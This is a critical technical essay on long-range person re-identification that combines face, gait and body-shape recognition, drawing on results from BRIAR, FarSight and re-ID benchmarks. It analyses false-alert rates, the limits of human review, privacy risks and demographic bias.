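The table gives results for the hard BRIAR videos, those taken from long distances or raised cameras. In each cell, the first figure is for videos in which the face is hidden, too small or otherwise unusable, and the second is for videos in which a face is visible and the head is at least 20 pixels high. In verification, the system checks whether a video shows one particular enrolled person, and the figure is the share of true pairs it accepts when the threshold lets through 0.1% of false pairs. Rank-20 comes from closed-set searches. The last column is FNIR at 1% FPIR, where lower is better.

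| | Verification | Rank-20 | Missed in open-set search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 30.7 / 66.4 | 42.9 / 80.0 | 82.5 / 57.1 |
| Gait | 61.2 / 66.3 | 90.6 / 93.2 | 78.3 / 75.9 |
| Body shape | 47.8 / 55.4 | 79.1 / 82.9 | 86.6 / 83.1 |
| All three | 65.0 / 83.1 | 91.0 / 95.5 | 69.3 / 44.9 |
| All three, 2024 version | 30.9 / 48.7 | 62.0 / 77.7 | 91.1 / 79.2 |

When the face is visible, combining face, gait and body shape accepts 83.1% of true pairs, nearly 17 points more than face or gait alone. When the face is unusable, most of the accuracy comes from gait. Adding face and body shape improves verification by 3.8 points and Rank-20 by only 0.4.

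Gait is much better at producing a shortlist than at deciding whether someone is enrolled. In videos where the face is visible, gait alone puts the right person in the top 20 for 93.2% of searches, but it misses 75.9% of enrolled people in open-set search, where the person may not be in the gallery. Many strangers evidently score almost as high as true matches, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most true matches. The top-20 measure is also generous, because the gallery has only about 880 people and at least 19 of the 20 names on every shortlist are wrong.

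Even the complete system misses 44.9% of enrolled people at 1% FPIR, and 69.3% when it can't use the face. These miss rates are too high for an automatic alarm that people rely on, though a shortlist might still be useful to an analyst with time to check it.

The improvement over the earlier version is nevertheless large. Liu, Ashbaugh and colleagues described that version in *FarSight* (2023) and presented it at a conference in January 2024. For videos with a visible face, the 2025 paper reports gains of 34.1 points in verification (its own table implies 34.4), 17.8 in Rank-20 and 34.3 in open-set search. Better encoders explain most of this. Gait alone went from 18.9% to 66.3% in verification, which is 17.6 points higher than the entire 2024 system. Early in the programme, its manager told AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that signatures like gait were "much less mature"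 than face recognition, but by 2025 the two were level in this test.

How much the quality weighting contributed is less clear. Zhu and colleagues tested QME on BRIAR with the same three encoders. Compared with a weighted sum that used the same weights for every video, QME raised verification from 84.0% to 84.5% with a visible face and from 62.6% to 67.9% without one. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a smaller version of the test, where QME gained 3.2 points over the simpler fusion with a visible face and 0.5 without one. Because the two comparisons use different baselines, together they show only that QME helps somewhat.

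A useless trait can also still lower accuracy when it has a low weight. On LTCC, where face recognition does badly, QME's Rank-1 accuracy fell from 75.3% with two body models to 73.8% after Zhu and colleagues added the face.

### How distance affects the face

FarSight's results pool all the distances in the test, so 83.1% is not its accuracy at 1,000 metres. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, show the effect of distance more clearly, though only for faces. They used videos of cooperative subjects, taken through a long lens, to search a gallery of 48,000 people. Recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, but became much less accurate from 650 metres.

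Face recognition in video has improved so much at ordinary distances that gait and body shape may add little when the face is visible. Hom and colleagues report that the best miss rate on video from a transport concourse fell from 35% in 2015 to 5% in 2024.

The NIST evaluation is also an outside check on FarSight. Liu and colleagues report that FarSight missed 32% of enrolled people in BRIAR videos at 1% FPIR, compared with 54% for the other team still in the programme and 53% and 66% for two commercial systems. The 32% is lower than the 44.9% in their own table because NIST's gallery was easier and included pictures resembling police mugshots. NIST excluded body and gait recognition from the evaluation, so the result is little evidence of how well the fusion works.

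Distance is a poor guide to recognition accuracy unless the lens is also known. *GaitFace* (2026), which introduces a data set for border crossings and surveillance, found that face models lost accuracy even within 100 metres and from raised cameras, but stayed accurate when the camera had optical zoom. Gait models did poorly when the viewpoint, clothing or carried items changed between sessions.

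BRIAR data collection has continued. FarSight's tests used five collections, and CVF's *CVPR 2026 Biometrics Workshop* (2026) lists a June 2026 paper that covers six.

### Newer fusion and gait models

Since FarSight, researchers have tried having a language model choose which traits to use. *FusionAgent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model that accepts images to choose which recognisers to run on each video. If the face is clear, it may run the face model first, check the name returned, and then either stop or run a body model too. This saves computation, and a back view never has to go through face recognition.

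FusionAgent is at best slightly more accurate than QME. On MEVID, a set of videos from 33 cameras in which people change clothes, FusionAgent has an mAP of 28.7% and a Rank-1 of 54.7%, compared with 28.2% and 55.7% for QME. *Identity World Model* (Ye, Narayan and Patel, 2026) reports these figures, and its own model, IDWorld, reaches 41.7% and 64.6% without a separate face recogniser. As with the fusion of infrared and colour pictures, a better encoder improved accuracy far more than a better way of combining scores did.

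IDWorld, published in November 2026, is designed to predict how a person would look under standard conditions. For training, an image editor redraws each person in a plain grey outfit, from the side and from behind, and other software produces a silhouette and a close-up of the head. Recognition models turn these pictures into features, and IDWorld learns to predict the features directly from the original video. Skipping the pictures during a search reduces the processing time from 67.1 to 5.9 milliseconds per frame. If one video shows a man from the front in a parka and another shows him from the side in a shirt, the system can compare them as if he wore the same outfit and was filmed from the same angle in both.

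IDWorld sets its fusion weights separately for each pair of videos, according to how they differ in camera height, walking direction and clothes. On CCGR-MINI, a gait dataset with 33 viewpoints, the original features alone had a Rank-1 accuracy of 87.2%. The best fusion with fixed weights lowered this to 82.4%, while weights set for each pair raised it to 89.2%.

The newest gait models handle changes of clothes well on familiar data. On CCPG, a gait dataset of 200 people, IDWorld ranks the right person first in 92.3% of searches across different outfits if it has trained on other people from that dataset. When it has trained only on a different dataset, CCGR-MINI, it does so in 39.4% of searches, up from 23.2% for the best earlier model in the same comparison. A new site with unfamiliar cameras and clothes would be closer to this second test than to the first.

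Coats also remain a problem. On another dataset, CASIA-B*, IDWorld's Rank-1 is 98.6% for people walking normally and 98.1% when they carry a bag, but 79.2% when they wear a coat. *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (September 2026) reports 64.8% for its model on the clothing test of SUSTech1K, where IDWorld reaches 80.5% without training on that dataset. The same paper lists results on GREW, a collection of people walking in uncontrolled settings, where Rank-1 rose from 46.3% for a 2019 model to 80.0% for a 2024 model.

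All these gait scores come from closed-set searches, where everyone being searched for is in the gallery. They don't test for the weakness that FarSight's gait encoder showed when some of those people were missing.

### Why a body is a different privacy matter from a coat

An embedding that mainly reflects clothing goes out of date when the person changes clothes. Monday's sightings of a woman in a red coat are of little use for finding her in a grey jacket on Thursday. If the embedding reflects her build and walk, the operator can link the sightings from both days, and perhaps link them to one from the previous winter. A store of such embeddings becomes more revealing as it grows, because each new visit can extend a person's history.

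It is uncertain how long a body embedding stays useful. The first FarSight paper calls body shape "a consistent identifier", though it notes that clothing and posture affect it. An adult's limb lengths barely change over several years, but weight does, and an injury or pregnancy can alter the way someone walks. It is reasonable to expect gait and body shape to persist for months or years, but the BRIAR results don't show how quickly accuracy declines, because they don't separate searches a week after enrolment from searches a year after it.

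People can cover their faces in public, but they have few ways to hide their build or gait. On CASIA-B*, a thick coat lowers accuracy, but the person is still recognised in roughly four out of five searches. At 300 metres, or under a drone, people may not know that a camera is there, so a sign at the entrance or a chance to object would be of little use.

Combining the traits makes it easier to identify someone whose face is covered. A demonstrator might show their face for a few seconds while leaving a station, then put on a mask before reaching the march. If face recognition matches them to a name at the station, the operator can store gait and body-shape embeddings from the same clip under that name and use them to search footage of the march. The search would still be possible after the face image was deleted, because the other two embeddings work without it.

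FarSight's three embeddings take up about 0.041 megabytes per person, so those for a million people would fit into roughly 40 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. For now, accuracy is a greater limit than storage. When the face is unusable, an open-set search misses about seven in ten of the people it should find, but a closed-set search still puts the right person on a list of 20 nine times out of ten. In the near term, the system is therefore more likely to be used to produce shortlists. With each list of 20, an analyst would then have a reason to look into at least 19 people whose only connection to the case is a similar build or walk.

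## How often matches are wrong outside the benchmarks

A Rank-1 score covers only queries whose correct match is in the gallery, so it doesn't measure how often an alert is right. That depends on how many other people pass the cameras and how often the system mistakes one of them for the target. Standard tests are also easier than real use, because the training and test images come from the same cameras and most people wear the same clothes throughout.

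In their survey, Ye and colleagues use "open-world" for tasks such as matching infrared images to colour ones or training without labels. In many of these tasks the person is still certain to be in the gallery, so an "open-world" test is not necessarily harder in this respect.

### One target among 10,000 passers-by

Suppose the police enrol a wanted man, and a station's system checks everyone who walks past against his picture. In one day 10,000 other people pass, and he passes once at most. At an FPIR of 1%, the system raises about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 false alerts. At 0.1%, it raises about ten. If he does pass, the share of alerts that are right is roughly

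(1 − FNIR) / [(1 − FNIR) + *n* × FPIR],

where *n* is the number of other people.

| FPIR | False alerts | Alerts that are right, if the system never misses him | Alerts that are right, if it misses him 42% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% | 37% |

Yao and colleagues measured the 42% miss rate on LTCC at 1% FPIR, for a model that put the right person first in 76.7% of closed-set queries. A model with a respectable Rank-1 score can therefore produce alerts that are wrong more than 99 times in 100. Every alert is false on a day when the man stays at home. The 42% is only a rough guide here, because their test enrolled about 60 people at a time instead of one. The lower two rows of the last column are also too favourable, since a stricter threshold makes the system miss more people.

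A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) points out for face recognition.

The calculation also depends on the operator knowing the FPIR. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, used the threshold that the software's developers recommend. An operator who does the same may not get the error rate from the developers' tests. Blur and very low resolution can raise FPIR, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how people and software handle poor face images. If the true rate at a badly lit entrance is 3%, the 100 false alerts become 300.

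### More cameras and shorter time windows

Now suppose the station has 20 cameras, everyone passes all of them, and the system checks each person afresh at each one. At 1% FPIR, this produces 10,000 × 20 × 0.01 = 2,000 false alerts a day.

How many people these alerts affect depends on whether the cameras' errors are independent. If they are, the chance that the system flags a given passer-by at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%, so about 1,800 innocent people trigger an alert. If the errors are fully correlated, the same 100 people look like the target to every camera, and each triggers 20 alerts. The real number is probably in between, because a man with the target's build and coat will resemble him from most angles, but a bad angle at one camera causes errors that the others don't make.

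The extra cameras also give the system more chances to find the target, so an operator could act only when several cameras agree. If errors were independent across cameras, only about ten of the 10,000 passers-by would trigger alerts at three or more. But this rule would not filter out someone who consistently looks like the target, and a reviewer is also most likely to mistake that person for the target.

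Limits on time and place are more useful. If the target left one camera's view at 14:05 and the next camera is two to ten minutes away, the system only has to check people who arrive there between 14:07 and 14:15. If that is 300 people, a 1% FPIR gives three false alerts instead of 100. With the same 42% miss rate, about one alert in six would be right.

When Fauzan and colleagues tested timing information on Market-1501, it corrected far more top-ranked matches than it spoiled. However, it can't help with the first sighting of the day, when the target could be anywhere, and it depends on the previous link being right. After one wrong link, the system searches the time window when the wrong person is likely to appear, and a plausible travel time makes the next mistake look more convincing.

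### Cameras the model has not seen

Researchers measure how well a model works at a new site by training it on one data set and testing it on another. Two studies did this with models that started from CLIP. *DiffReID* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step, to refine the embeddings. *Multi-Grained Vision-Language Alignment for Domain Generalized Person Re-Identification* (2026) presents MUVA, which learns separate features for the head, upper body and legs. The table shows results on MSMT17.

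| Training images | DiffReID, Rank-1 / mAP | MUVA, Rank-1 / mAP |
|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 itself | 91.2 / 79.0 | 89.0 / 72.2 |
| Market-1501 only | 51.5 / 24.6 | 56.8 / 27.6 |
| Several other data sets | 52.6 / 26.8 | 63.1 / 34.5 |

DiffReID's first result was wrong for nearly half of queries when the model was trained on Market-1501, and for about one in eleven when it was trained on MSMT17. mAP fell even more, so an operator who wants every sighting of a person would lose more than one who needs a single good match. Training on several other data sets helped MUVA noticeably but DiffReID very little.

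Transfer in the other direction, from MSMT17 to Market-1501, works better. Both models had a Rank-1 of about 83%, compared with 96.1% and 94.9% after training on Market-1501 itself. MSMT17 has more cameras and includes indoor and outdoor scenes, which probably prepares a model better for a new place. Market-1501 is also an easier test. Even so, DiffReID's share of wrong first results rose from 3.9% to 17.5%.

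Accuracy can fall much further when the pictures are of a different kind. Balasubramanian tested a CLIP-ReID model trained on MSMT17 and found an mAP of 66.2% there, 50.6% on Market-1501, 39.8% on CUHK03 (another campus collection), and 7.9% on press and street photographs of celebrities. His score on MSMT17 is about seven points below the published one, so the other figures may be low too, but the drop on the celebrity photographs is much larger than that gap.

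According to the survey *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (2025), models tend to overfit to backgrounds, brightness and the style of particular cameras, which is partly why they do worse at new sites. One remedy is instance normalisation, which rescales each picture's features by their own average and spread. This removes much of a camera's tint, but it can also remove details that distinguish people, since a blue cast and a blue coat both change the picture's colours. Many models therefore combine it with batch normalisation, which uses averages over many pictures and preserves more of these details.

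Techniques that improve matching on familiar cameras can make it worse on others. When the MUVA researchers trained their model on Market-1501 and tested it on MSMT17, adding the usual random cropping and blanking out to the training lowered Rank-1 from 56.8% to 55.1%. They suggest that these steps destroy details of body parts that their model needs.

An operator could fine-tune a model on its own footage, but someone would have to label the same people across its cameras. The cross-dataset scores are also closed-set, so they show that the ranking gets worse at a new site but don't give the false alert rate there.

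### A change of clothes

In tests of clothing changes, the choice of gallery images matters as much as the choice of people. *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) describes three such tests. In the same-clothes test, each person wears one outfit in both the query and the gallery. In the changed-clothes test, the outfits always differ. In the general test, some gallery images of a person show the outfit from the query and others may not, so a model can often rank a correct image first by matching the outfit.

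The two usual data sets are PRCC, with 221 people in two outfits each, and LTCC, with 152 people in as many as 14 outfits. In *MINER*, Nir, Strugo and Shamir (2026) report some of the best results on both. Their method fine-tunes an existing model on difficult examples, namely different people who look alike and the same person in outfits that look least alike. They also tested CLIP-ReID, which was not trained to handle changes of clothes.

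| Model and test | PRCC, Rank-1 / mAP | LTCC, Rank-1 / mAP |
|---|---|---|
| MINER, same clothes (PRCC) or general (LTCC) | 100.0 / 99.4 | 93.8 / 67.7 |
| MINER, changed clothes | 74.5 / 70.0 | 60.9 / 33.3 |
| CLIP-ReID, changed clothes | 17.5 / 18.0 | 17.3 / 8.3 |

On PRCC, MINER's first result was always correct when people wore the same clothes, but one in four was wrong when they changed. CLIP-ReID ranks the right person first for about 95% of queries on Market-1501, but its first result was wrong for more than four in five queries on both data sets. An operator who chose it for its Market-1501 score would have a system that relies mostly on clothing to match people.

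Accuracy has improved considerably since 2022. A convolutional model from that year reached 55.2% on PRCC and 40.1% on LTCC in the same comparison. But MINER needs training images with labels for each outfit and at least two outfits per person, which ordinary surveillance footage doesn't provide. Nir and colleagues also trained a separate model for each data set, so each was tested on cameras it had seen in training. Matching is harder when both the clothes and the cameras are new. The gait model IDWorld, for example, scored much lower on an unfamiliar data set.

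### Larger galleries and closer lookalikes

A larger gallery makes false matches both more frequent and more convincing, because it is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the target. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) measured this for faces. The researchers searched galleries that did not contain the person in the query, so the top result was always somebody else. Its average similarity to the person in the query was 0.181 with 500 images in the gallery, 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with 24,000.

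The analysis covered only 22 cases, and the exact values apply to one face matcher. The same trend should hold for body matching, since the closest of 24,000 wrong candidates will normally be closer than the closest of 500. The station with 20 cameras and 10,000 visitors would add about 200,000 tracks a day, over twelve times the number of images in the Market-1501 gallery.

### Faulty crops and mixed-up tracks

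Benchmarks also leave out some errors that happen before matching begins. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* lists eleven data sets, and people drew the crops by hand in seven of them, including all four of the small sets that researchers typically reserve for testing models on unfamiliar cameras. Market-1501, CUHK03, DukeMTMC and MSMT17 used automatic detectors, so they contain some badly placed crops. But anyone the detector missed is still left out of the test.

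Detection and tracking errors add to the matcher's own. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the people who pass, the tracker keeps 95% of their tracks free of other people, and the matcher finds 58% of targets in clean tracks. If the system needs all three steps to succeed, it finds 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.58 = 52% of targets.

Tracking errors can also lead to accusations against the wrong person. In an example clip from Liu and colleagues, three people are separate at frame 110 and overlap at frame 220. By frame 240, the standard tracker has swapped their labels. After a swap, a track that begins with the target continues with a stranger. Even a perfect matcher would then find more pictures of the stranger and add them to the target's route. In systems with several sensors, the same kind of error can put two people into one query.

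### What human review can catch

Operators often answer these figures by pointing out that a person checks every match, but that person's mistakes also count toward the error rate of the whole process. *Peepers & Pixels* describes this process in police face recognition, where the software compares the query with the gallery and an examiner then decides which candidate, if any, becomes an investigative lead. The examiner can choose the wrong person or overlook the right one.

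Suppose reviewers correctly reject 90% of false alerts and accept 90% of true ones. In the example with 100 false alerts and a 42% miss rate, they would approve ten false alerts and an average of 0.52 true ones, so about one in twenty approved matches would be right. For most approved matches to be right, reviewers would have to reject more than 99.4% of the false alerts. Time is also a limit, since reviewing the 2,000 alerts from 20 cameras would take 33 hours at one minute each.

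Experiments with faces suggest that 90% is optimistic for most reviewers. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a target among candidates that software had picked from a database of passport photographs. Participants made errors in more than half of the trials with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. The task was hard because the software had already selected the closest lookalikes, as a re-ID search would.

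People can often identify someone from the body when the face is little help. In *Unaware Person Recognition From the Body When Face Identification Fails* (2013), Rice, Phillips and colleagues used pairs of photographs in which the faces gave almost no useful information about identity. Participants were near chance with the face alone but accurate with the whole person, and just as accurate when the face was hidden. Yet they reported relying mainly on the face. A reviewer's explanation of a match may therefore not reflect what they based the decision on. The study doesn't show how accurate people would be with lookalikes selected by a body-matching model, or with someone who has changed clothes.

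A system's output also influences the person reviewing it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label that attributed a judgment of "same" or "different" to a computer or another person. The labels didn't change how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how readily volunteers called a pair a match. A reviewer who sees only pairs that the system has flagged may therefore approve more true matches and more false ones. Hiding the score and mixing in pairs that the operator knows to be different would reduce this influence and show how often each reviewer approves a false match.

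A witness's identification is not an independent check either if the suspect came from a search. In the lineup study, the lookalike's similarity to the person in the query rose to 0.406 as the gallery grew, while the lookalike's similarity to the other people in the lineup stayed between 0.12 and 0.15. An innocent person whom software found in a large gallery could therefore stand out to a witness who remembers the culprit well. If the witness picks that person, the police appear to have two pieces of evidence, but both depend on the same resemblance.

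### Testing a system in use

Market-1501, MSMT17, PRCC, LTCC and BRIAR are recorded datasets, and the error rates measured on them are not those of a system in daily use. Even NIST's independent test of FarSight used recordings of 424 volunteers, with a frontal photograph of each in the gallery. The test covered only faces, so it gives little indication of how often a body-matching system would cause the wrong person to be stopped in a station.

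A police force or independent laboratory running a field test of re-ID would have to count everyone who passed the cameras, every alert, and how many alerts were correct. To measure misses, it would also need volunteers who walk through at known times and return on other days in different clothes. The test would need many volunteers and passers-by. With 50 volunteers and a true detection rate of 58%, chance alone could move the measured rate by about 14 points in either direction. At a true FPIR of 0.1%, a day with 10,000 passers-by could easily produce anywhere from four to 17 false alerts, so one day with few false alerts would be weak evidence that the system is safe to rely on.

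## Demographic differences in what models encode and whom they mismatch

An FPIR is an average over many people. A rate of 1% could mean 1% for every group, or 0.2% for half of the passers-by and 1.8% for the other half. Researchers have to count errors separately for each group to tell the difference. They can't infer these error rates from how much an embedding reveals about someone's sex, build or race. An embedding could reveal everyone's sex and still produce equal error rates for men and women. The system could also miss dark-skinned people more often even if the embedding held no trace of skin colour, because underexposed pictures of them lack the detail that the model compares.

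### How much an embedding reveals about the body

*AttriBE* (Pal, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly re-ID embeddings depend on four attributes the models were not trained to predict: gender, body mass index (BMI, weight divided by height squared), pitch (how far the view is tilted up or down) and yaw (which way the person is turned).

Their measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an embedding *F* and an attribute *A*, it is

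I(F; A) = Σ p(f, a) log [p(f, a) / (p(f) p(a))],

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous values. The ratio compares how often an embedding and an attribute value occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For unrelated variables the ratio is always one, its logarithm is zero, and so is the mutual information. If half the people are women and the embedding always reveals who is one, the value is log 2 = 0.69. If it allows only a guess that is right 90% of the time, the value is 0.37.

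Nobody can tabulate these probabilities for embeddings with hundreds of numbers, so Pal and colleagues used a neural estimate called MINE. A small network *T* receives an embedding and an attribute value and returns a number. Training maximises

mean of T over real pairs − log(mean of e^T over mismatched pairs).

A real pair might combine a man's embedding with his own BMI, while a mismatched pair would combine it with a BMI drawn at random. The more the embedding reveals about BMI, the better the network can distinguish them. In theory, the resulting estimate never exceeds the true mutual information. Pal and colleagues trained the network five times for each attribute and layer and averaged the results.

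They applied this to 704,999 frames of 2,077 BRIAR volunteers (887 men and 1,190 women) and to three transformer models. In the last layer of all three, BMI had the highest value, followed by pitch, gender and yaw. In the PFD model, BMI rose from about 0.6 in the early layers to more than 1.2 in the last, while yaw peaked at about 0.75 halfway through and fell to about 0.4. In SemReID, gender settled at about 0.13 by the end of training and yaw dropped to nearly zero. This is roughly as expected, since build is more useful for recognising a person than the direction they face.

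The order of BMI and gender means less than it seems because the two scores have different maximums. The sample is 57% women, so the total uncertainty about gender is only about 0.68, and no embedding could score higher than that, however plainly it revealed gender. BMI takes many values, so its maximum is much higher. Pal and colleagues advise caution in comparing attributes for this reason.

Pal and colleagues then tested SemReID on 251 people filmed in colour and in three bands of infrared. Pitch became about as strong as BMI, both at roughly 2 to 2.5, followed by yaw, then age, with gender far behind. They suggest that the model relies more on structural cues when it has to match infrared to colour. But the ranking was much the same for the colour images in this data set, so the change may come from its people and poses, which vary less than in BRIAR. The estimates are also rough, since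 those for identity ranged from 4 to 6, although the maximum possible information about identity among 251 people is log 251 = 5.5.

### What an outsider could infer from stored embeddings

Suppose someone copies a shop's stored embeddings, without any pictures or names. If they can also run the shop's encoder, they can embed pictures of volunteers whose build and gender they know, train a small classifier on those embeddings, and apply it to the stolen ones. According to *A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (Pal, Huang and Chellappa, 2025), Metz and colleagues used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict gender from body embeddings.

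PFD's value of 1.2 gives a rough idea of how precise a guess about BMI could be. If BMI and the embedding followed a joint normal distribution, that much information would shrink the uncertainty to e^(−1.2), or 30%, of its original size. Where BMI has a standard deviation of 6 points, the guess would typically be off by about 1.8 points. That is enough to tell most obese people from most people of normal weight, which is health information the shop never meant to record. Combined with the time and place of each sighting, it could also help identify someone.

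This may overstate the risk for strangers. Every frame of a volunteer carries the same BMI, so the estimating network can do well by identifying the volunteer and outputting a memorised number. Pal and colleagues do not describe testing on volunteers kept out of training, which would rule this out, and a thief with a database of strangers could not use this shortcut. The low value for gender is not very reassuring, since a stronger classifier might detect what a small network missed. AttriBE has no labels for race or skin tone, so it does not measure how much these embeddings reveal about them.

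### Error rates by group for bodies and gait

Pal and colleagues report no error rates by group, and such figures are hard to find for re-ID or gait. Rathgeb, Drozdowski and colleagues (2021) summarised expert views from universities, industry and government in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems*. They noted that the vast majority of fairness research concerned faces, and that other traits, particularly behavioural ones, still needed investigation. *Trait of Gait* (2019) listed ethnic differences among the least explored questions in its field.

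The available data make such tests difficult. According to *Trait of Gait*, the people in the CASIA gait data sets are Chinese and those in USF, another well-known set, are largely American, but a difference in accuracy between the two could come from the cameras, the clothes or the ground people walked on. *Gait Recognition in the Wild* (2022) describes GREW as balanced by gender but skewed in race, age group and dress because of where and when it was filmed. *GaitFace* records age, gender and skin colour so that researchers can test for fairness. Women make up 45.7% of its volunteers, but most of the volunteers have lighter skin.

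A test would also have to be large. If the true FPIR is 0.1% for one group and 0.2% for another, 10,000 searches in each group would give about 10 false alerts in the first and 20 in the second. Chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

None of these works gives error rates for disabled people or for people in religious dress, so the effects on both groups can only be guessed. A system might miss someone more often if their limp varies from day to day, but a constant, unusual limp could make a person easier to follow. A long, loose garment hides the legs much as a coat does, and coats make gait models less accurate.

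### CityGuard's subgroup table

In one recent re-ID paper, *CityGuard*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) do give results by group. Their system adds noise to its embeddings for privacy. They report that it reduces disparities by 52% to 78% across race, gender, ethnicity and language, compared with four versions of general image-and-text models. They say the results come from RAP, a data set of pedestrians.

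RAP has no labels for three of those four attributes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Richly Annotated Dataset for Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, built it from the footage of 26 cameras in a shopping mall. Annotators labelled gender, age, body shape, role (such as customer or clerk), hair, clothes, bags and actions. They did not label race, ethnicity or preferred language, the last of which can't be determined from a still image. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) gives a partial list of label names, which includes "BodyFat" and "hs-BlackHair" but nothing on race. For a larger version of RAP, with 84,928 images, *An Attention-Based Deep Learning Model for Multiple Pedestrian Attributes Recognition* (2020) lists the soft biometrics (traits that narrow down who someone is without singling them out) as gender, age, body figure, hairstyle and hair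 colour.

The baseline figures in the CityGuard table evidently come from a medical study, *FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well CLIP and a similar model, BLIP2, detect the eye disease glaucoma. All 16 baseline rows match that study's after rounding, and the 40 scores for individual groups match to the second decimal place. For example, both papers give CLIP scores of 79.74, 73.60 and 77.82 under race. In *FairCLIP*, these scores measure how well the model separates patients with glaucoma from patients without it, among Asian, Black and White patients. *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as eye scans and clinical notes from 10,000 patients, with race, ethnicity and preferred language on record, which explains why the CityGuard table has a row for language even though it is about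 pedestrians.

CityGuard's own rows have problems too. Its overall score is 98.5 in the part on race but 92.4 in the part on language, while the baselines' overall scores stay the same throughout. Grouping the same people differently should not change the overall score on a test, unless the researchers trained a separate model for each attribute. Fu and colleagues give the language gap as 2.17 points, but that is the gap between the first two groups, and the third scores 3.31 points below the first. On one of the two disparity measures for gender, a baseline has a lower disparity than CityGuard, 0.4 against 0.9.

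The claimed reduction therefore comes from comparing a re-ID system with models that diagnose an eye disease. It is not evidence that CityGuard treats groups of pedestrians more equally, and the table doesn't fill the gap in the re-ID literature.

### What tests of face recognition have found

Differences between groups are much better documented for faces. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), reports of them go back at least to a US evaluation in 2002. Rathgeb and colleagues note that many commercial algorithms showed differences of orders of magnitude in NIST's large tests. NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects found the most false positives among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and the fewest among Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which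 suggests that the differences depend partly on the training data.

The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the face search that police use with the Police National Database, and the government published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, the FPIR (the share of searches for people absent from the database that return a false match) was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (Sarridis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) recommends looking at combinations of race, age and gender because overall accuracy often masks such gaps.

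Researchers disagree about what causes demographic differences in face recognition. *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021) reviews studies that found more false positives for women and for the youngest and oldest people, and weaker performance for ethnic groups under-represented in training. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* reviews studies with mixed findings on skin tone. One linked darker skin to lower similarity between two pictures of the same person. Another suggested that skin tone did not drive the lower accuracy for African Americans. A third found that accuracy fell as skin got darker but rose again for the darkest tone.

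Some faces are also never matched because the detection software misses them. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested whether commercial software still finds faces in deliberately degraded images. The relative error was 8.5% for people with lighter skin and 9.7% for those with darker skin. Among masculine-presenting people aged 19 to 45, errors were 35% higher for those with darker skin. Dim light raised errors for both skin types.

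### Which causes apply to bodies

Of the causes of demographic differences in face recognition, unbalanced training data is the most likely to apply to body recognition too. Like a face encoder, a body encoder learns from its training pictures which details distinguish people, so it may learn fewer useful details for groups that rarely appear in them. The gait data sets are clearly skewed, but how much this raises the error rate for any group is unknown.

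Similar clothing within a group should affect body-based re-identification more than face recognition. A model such as CLIP-ReID relies heavily on clothes, so it has few cues to distinguish two women in black abayas or two pupils in the same school uniform, and it will probably confuse them more often than two people who dress differently. The mechanism is well supported, but only a test that reports error rates by group could show how large the effect is.

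The effect of how cameras expose dark skin is more conjectural. Skin often takes up little of a whole-body picture, and a dark coat loses detail in dim light whoever wears it. If a person detector has the same weakness as the face detectors, dark-skinned people would be missing from the gallery more often, and some searches would fail to find them, including a search for a lost child. The face figures don't show whether person detectors have this weakness.

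Text search adds another risk because many re-ID models start from CLIP. Bansal and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP associated words such as "felon" and "terrorist" with particular races. A search for "suspicious man" could therefore return people from some groups more often than others. Re-ID training changes CLIP's weights only slightly, so some of these associations may survive it, though that is also a guess.

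An unbalanced watchlist can cause more false matches for one group than another, even when the matcher is equally accurate within each group. Rathgeb and colleagues call this the watchlist imbalance effect. False matches are much more likely between people of the same group, so a passer-by from a group with many entries on the list has more chances to be falsely matched. Suppose a list holds 800 people from one group and 200 from another, false matches between the groups are negligible, and each comparison within a group has a one in 100,000 chance of a false match. The FPIR is then about 0.8% for the first group and 0.2% for the second.

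### One threshold, two false match rates

A small shift in similarity scores can produce a large difference in errors. Suppose the scores for images of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average is 0.20 in group A and 0.25 in group B, perhaps because people in B dress more alike. Two images of the same person score 0.65 on average in both groups, with the same spread.

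| Threshold | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Missed true matches, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 6.7% |
| 0.55 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 15.9% |

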